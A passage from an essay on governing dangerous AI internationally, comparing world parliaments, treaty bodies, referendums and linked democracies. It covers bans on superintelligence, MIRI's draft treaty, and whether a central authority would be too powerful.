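| Members' control | Thin | Fails where governments are unelected | Good over the decision, poor over carrying it out | Good at home, none abroad |

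Combining the designs would remove some of these failures. For instance, a treaty body could inspect and enforce while an assembly and a referendum decided the largest questions. But of the four designs, only a world parliament with an army could bind a great power that refuses, so any combination without one would be unable to do so.

### Stopping and steering

A body might need less power, and less agreement, if it only had to prevent things. Three blocs that cannot agree on a climate policy may all reject a policy of doubling emissions. A distinction in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) explains why. (This is Frank Lovett, not the Adam Lovett who wrote with Jake Zuehl.) Shoppers who together move a price are a mere multitude with no common purpose. A company is a group agent, with a lasting will that covers an open-ended range of situations. People who boycott a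 company fall in between, as a team with what Lovett and Pettit call an "episodic will", which covers only the few situations in which their aims happen to coincide. The boycotters must agree to stop buying, but they don't have to agree on what the company should make instead.

Stopping a technology is like a boycott in this respect. In September 2026, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Someone who wants AI doctors and someone who wants no AI at all can both support that. Steering a technology is much more demanding. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* focuses on a project that several democracies, including the United States, would sponsor and oversee together. They would have to settle how fast to go, who does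 the work, what the system should refuse to do and who gets the profits. These questions are connected, so majority votes on each one separately could produce contradictory decisions, and sharing out the profits is like dividing the dollar. A team with an episodic will can't keep making such decisions, so the members would need to become a group agent.

Stopping needs less agreement about what people want, but more compliance. A few willing countries can build something on their own, but a worldwide halt fails if one capable country carries on. The most detailed draft agreement for such a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes superintelligent AI is likely to kill everyone. They estimated that if the United States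 paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next competitor caught up.

How much agreement a stop needs also depends on what happens when people disagree. In the talks on autonomous weapons, states could keep developing the weapons until everyone agreed to a rule, so a single objector could block a ban. MIRI's draft instead requires written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector for medium-sized training runs, so either inspector can block a run. The hard part of moving from the first arrangement to the second is getting the agreement of everyone who could defy the new one.

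People can also agree to stop AI development for different reasons, which makes a ban easier to start and harder to end. Suppose a third of the world fears extinction, a third fears unemployment, and a third fears that a few people will seize power. They vote unanimously for a ban. Ten years later, researchers prove that the systems won't cause extinction, but two thirds of the world still wants the ban because the proof doesn't address their fears. The blocs must now confront the disagreement they avoided at the start in order to decide whether to lift the ban.

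### A ban until the public agrees

The Statement on Superintelligence raises all of these difficulties in one sentence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, released it on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists supporters as different as Hinton, a pioneer of AI, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. The signatories want to ban the development of AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. They want the ban to stay until scientists broadly agree that developers will build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in".

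The signatories disagree about what they signed. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, signed it on the understanding that it would not stop ordinary AI. Nobody can measure in advance whether a training run will produce a superintelligence, so MIRI's draft instead limits the amount of computation, with a limit so low that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by the middle of 2025. People who agree with the statement may still disagree about where to set that limit.

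The sentence does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met. With the Statement, the institute published a poll of Americans in which 64 per cent said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current, unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't support that conclusion, because someone can reject unregulated development and still want their country to win a regulated race. A poll in one country also could not show agreement among the world's public.

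Judging the science would be hard too. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers giving the job to a council of experts. AI companies would put great effort into meeting the letter of whatever test the council set, and opponents might work just as hard to keep the ban after the danger had passed. Finke looked at earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that they mostly regulate what happens when a state wants to leave early, and that none specifies the conditions under which its purpose has been fulfilled. A ban that lasts until a stated condition is met would therefore be close to unprecedented.

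Each of the four designs could supply a judge and a rule. The rules in the table are illustrations, since the Statement specifies none.

| Design | Who judges the science | How it measures public buy-in | If one major state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| World parliament | A panel that the parliament appoints | Two thirds of the members vote to lift the ban | It loses the vote, and someone must then make it obey |
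| Treaty body | A panel that governments appoint | Governments vote on behalf of their publics | It stays out or leaves, and the others try to cut off its chips |
| Random assembly and referendums | The assembly, after hearing rival experts | A worldwide vote | Nobody can hold the vote there or enforce the result |
| Linked democracies | Each state's own advisers | Each state's own election or referendum | It builds when it likes |

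The linked democracies do worst. If thirty of them keep the ban and one lifts it, that one can build a superintelligence that affects all the others. The most eager public would in effect decide for the rest. China would be outside the arrangement because it is not a democracy.

A referendum fits the phrase "public buy-in" best, since the public votes directly, but it still needs a threshold. If five billion people voted and 55 per cent of them said yes, more than two billion would have said no, and few people would call that strong buy-in. Switzerland changes its constitution only if most voters and most cantons agree. A similar rule for world regions would stop one populous continent from deciding for the others, but it would also let a few small regions block something that most people wanted. A world parliament could vote sooner, but its members would have been elected on many other issues,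 so their votes would be weaker evidence of what the public thinks about this one. Americans would hold about 4 per cent of the seats and could easily be outvoted, but their government would still have most of the means to ignore the result.

The treaty body is the only design anyone has worked out in detail for this case. Scher and colleagues present their draft as an illustration of how the Statement's prohibition could work in practice. An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the body by consensus, so both would have to agree before it raised the limits. The other parties could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. The conditions they suggest for lifting the restrictions include a long record of success in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreement among experts that the methods work,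 and strong controls on misuse. The draft thus keeps the Statement's condition of scientific agreement but omits public buy-in, and it gives the decision to two governments that rule about a fifth of humanity. Under an alternative text, *Article III* from If Anyone Builds It, a conference of all the parties would elect the council, which would spread power more widely but still only among governments.

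Under MIRI's draft, a state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If a state that has left or never joined tries to build a superintelligence, the members may respond with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. This might work against a small country, but it would risk nuclear war with the United States or China, so there would probably be no ban if either of them refused to take part.

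Finke recommends a gentler agreement, with limits that would last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. The parties would then have to accept those conditions, agree on a two-year extension or end the agreement. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could leave at four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. If the parties agreed on nothing, the limits would apparently lapse, whereas MIRI's would continue. The Statement's wording is closer to MIRI's, because it makes the ban the default and puts the burden on those who want to lift it. That protects a public that has doubts, but it gives a state that expects to win the race a reason never to join.

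### Whether one centre would be too powerful

The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the Statement because enforcing it would take a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. According to thezvi, Tegmark answered that people were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to carry out. He was right, because a country that tolerates child labour does not endanger the children of every other country. Scher and colleagues offer a better reply to Ball, arguing that if a company builds a superintelligence and manages to control it, between one and ten people may end up with that power and very little to check them. The organisation Ball describes would at least have several governments watching one another.

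Kant similarly feared that a world government would become a "soulless despotism", because its leaders would abuse their power and nobody could check them. Today people can flee a tyrant and find shelter in another state, but under a world state they would have nowhere to go. The objection is strongest against a world parliament with its own army. It is weaker against a body that could only inspect and shut down large data centres, although even that body would need to watch a great many people.

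Alexander Wendt claimed in 2003 that a world state is inevitable. He argued that people and states keep struggling for recognition as equals, and that this struggle will eventually produce a common authority with a constitution and control over armed force. If he is right, Kant's fear would be a reason to design the world state carefully, since nobody could prevent it. But Pettit thinks the division of the world into states is close to irreversible and a single world state is an unlikely extreme. Nobody can test either prediction soon. Wendt's argument also sets no date, so whichever of them is right, anyone who wants a decision about AI in the next few years has to plan for a world of many states.

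Thomas Simpson's objection applies even to a body that its members control perfectly. In Pettit's republican tradition, a person is free only if nobody has an uncontrolled power to interfere with them. A slave with a kind master is not free, because the master could stop being kind. The state has great power to interfere, so the people must be able to control it, if necessary by resisting together. Simpson argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that this requirement defeats the theory. If the people could team up against their government, they could also team up against any one person, and only their self-restraint prevents it. The people would then dominate each individual as the kind master dominates the slave. By the same reasoning, the customers in a café would dominate you, because they could join together to throw you out.

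Lovett and Pettit reply that a set of people who might form a team does not yet have a team's abilities. Suppose a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two of her neighbours could overpower her together. Two neighbours who wanted to attack her would have to know that they both wanted to, and they would need an obvious plan, such as a place to meet. In a decent society, it would be dangerous for either to ask the other. Citizens who are ready to resist a lawless government meet these conditions, because they know that others will back them and have civic groups to organise them. They do not meet them for persecuting a random neighbour, and anyone who proposed it would probably turn the others against himself. Lovett and Pettit concede that some groups do meet the conditions for persecuting someone. When a Black customer walked into a café in the American South in the early twentieth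 century, the white customers all knew that they would support whoever told him to leave, so they dominated him even if nobody spoke.

The reply works for random individuals and much less well for unpopular minorities, as the café example shows. It also implies that the organisation humanity would need to control its future would remove some of the obstacles that now protect individuals from humanity. At present the world's people lack the common knowledge and the plan that would make them a capable team. Supporters of the Statement, including thezvi, want it to create common knowledge that many people oppose a rush to superintelligence. A world parliament would also supply a standing plan, because a majority could turn on a minority simply by passing a law. Courts and guaranteed rights could protect individuals instead, and so could a narrow remit, since a body that can vote only on training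 runs cannot vote to expel anyone.

Some theorists would avoid the problem by keeping power dispersed. Zürn compared several models of democracy beyond the state and judged the most plausible to be a pluralist one, with power spread over many levels and various democratic checks at each. Dispersal can also be safer. If ten independent centres of power each had a 10 per cent chance of falling to a tyrant in the next century, the chance of all ten falling would be one in ten billion, compared with one in ten for a single world state with the same weakness. Real centres are not independent, since they copy one another and may come to rely on the same few AI models, but dispersal would still be much safer.

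The same arithmetic shows that dispersal increases the risk when one failure is enough to ruin everyone. If each of the ten centres has a 10 per cent chance of releasing something catastrophic, the chance that at least one of them does is about 65 per cent. Having many centres therefore reduces the risk of tyranny but increases the risk from a technology that any one of them could misuse. This supports a common body with authority over only the few dangers of that kind, and considerably weakens the case for a general world government.
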